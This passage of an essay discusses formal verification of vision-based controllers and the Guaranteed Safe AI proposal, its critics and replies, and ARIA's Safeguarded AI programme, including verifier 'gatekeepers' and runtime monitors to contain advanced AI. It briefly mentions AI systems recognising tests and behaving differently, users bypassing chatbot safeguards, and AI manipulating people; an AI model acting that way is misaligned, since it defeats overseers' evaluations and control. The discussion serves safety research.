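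When a system uses a camera, the error bound is the hard part to establish. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) separates closed-loop verification into work on controllers with a few fully connected layers, which are relatively straightforward to verify, and work on systems that rely on vision. The first kind of controller receives only a few numbers, so a box that gives a range for each number is a sensible set of inputs. An image has thousands of numbers, and such a box describes poorly what a camera might see.

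If a black pole in front of a white wall moves by one pixel in the camera image, the pixels along one edge change from white to black and those along the other edge from black to white. A box that allows each pixel to change by 1 per cent excludes the new image, so a proof for that box does not cover this movement. A box large enough to include the new image lets every edge pixel take any shade independently, and almost none of the resulting images could come from a real camera. The verifier may then reject the network because of an image that will never occur.

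A more useful specification would describe how the scene produces the image, including lighting, dirt on the lens and objects nobody expected. The proof would then depend on models of the camera and the scene as well as the plant. Seshia and colleagues ask how one would even specify a module that distinguishes people from other objects. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object. This removes the need to define "person" in pixels, but a proof that the car keeps this distance still has to relate the images to the positions of real objects.

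An intermediate step is to verify the vision network's output. *From Decoupled to Coupled* does this for networks that detect keypoints, which are chosen points on an object. It limits the errors in these points jointly, which matters because the errors combine. If every detected corner of a landing pad shifts slightly left, the pad only seems to have moved, but if opposite corners shift in opposite directions, it seems to have turned. A proven limit on these errors could serve as the sensor bound in a closed-loop proof, but only for the image changes that the verification covered.

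Where no proof is available, the bound has to come from tests. By the earlier calculation for test runs, 6,908 independent images without an error above 0.5 degrees only show that the rate of larger errors is at most 0.1 per cent. At 100 images a second, this allows one bad reading every ten seconds on average. A single reading that is wrong by 5 degrees would barely move the pendulum, but a run of them is dangerous, and low sun or a dirty lens affects many consecutive images in the same way. The test must therefore sample whole situations as well as single frames.

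### Can such proofs extend to general AI systems?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia and Abate, propose extending this form of argument to much more capable systems. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a quantitative bound. In a control problem, these correspond to the plant model, the safety property and the checker.

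Dalrymple and colleagues start their case with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions that may change. A million miles without an intervention is weak evidence about the next million if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around automated cars. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently. They compare the situation with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

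Critics mainly attack the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical systems. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that brought the Perseverance rover to Mars, but that proof did not cover the landing or a defective transistor. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather study specific threats directly.

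A co-author's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantee concerns a model but argues that the model only has to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. For the same reason, the model does not need complete data about the initial state.

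A sound model doesn't have to simulate the world exactly, but it can still be too loose to prove safety. Suppose the small plant also has a disturbance w, so that x' = 1.1x + u + w, and states with |x| > 2 are unsafe. If real disturbances never exceed 0.3 in size, a model that allows 0.4 is sound, and the controller u = −0.5x is provably safe. A model that allows 2.1 is also sound, but no controller can be proved safe under it, because a single disturbance could push the state past the limit whatever the controller does. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers can find bounds for the open world that are both true and tight enough to prove safety.

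The two sides disagree about this in the case of synthetic DNA. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate a minimal cell for 20 minutes. The reply proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, given the proteins on the cell's surface. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because the check over-approximates the danger, it would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, and the reply concedes that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, which would not require a protein for entry.

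Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This is a strong objection to proofs about the network itself, but a weaker one to the architecture in the reply, where a verifier, like a shield, checks the system's outputs before they take effect. In one version, a simple backup controller takes over if the advanced one is about to leave the region from which the backup can recover. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead, which also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods.

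Dickson also claims that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can contain probabilities, so the aim is to bound the rate of harm. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if its guarantee were real. But monitoring is useful because the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor tests whether the model still fits.

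The reply concedes most on scope. It recommends the approach for well-understood problems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, chaotic systems or problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet the approach is also meant to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. In another comment on the reply, a reader asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Restricting the system to outputs that a verifier can check, such as a power grid schedule, avoids this question for those tasks, but it is unclear how much useful work can be done under that restriction.

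### The change of course at ARIA

The clearest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed. It originally aimed to demonstrate the full workflow in safety-critical industries. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the workflow because general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme turned to broader tools for mathematical assurance. A formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure was a leading candidate for a first demonstration.

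In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) reports that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to these tools. Under its original plan, the programme also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, now the programme's director, considers a timely international consensus less likely and prioritises making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme still intends its tools to be used for controlling physical systems, among other applications, and wants them to support neural certificates, among other methods.

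The stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the poorer prospects for agreement, not the critics' arguments. But the new focus avoids part of their objection, because a program's code defines its behaviour far more completely than any equation describes traffic or a human body. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Ammann expects that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.
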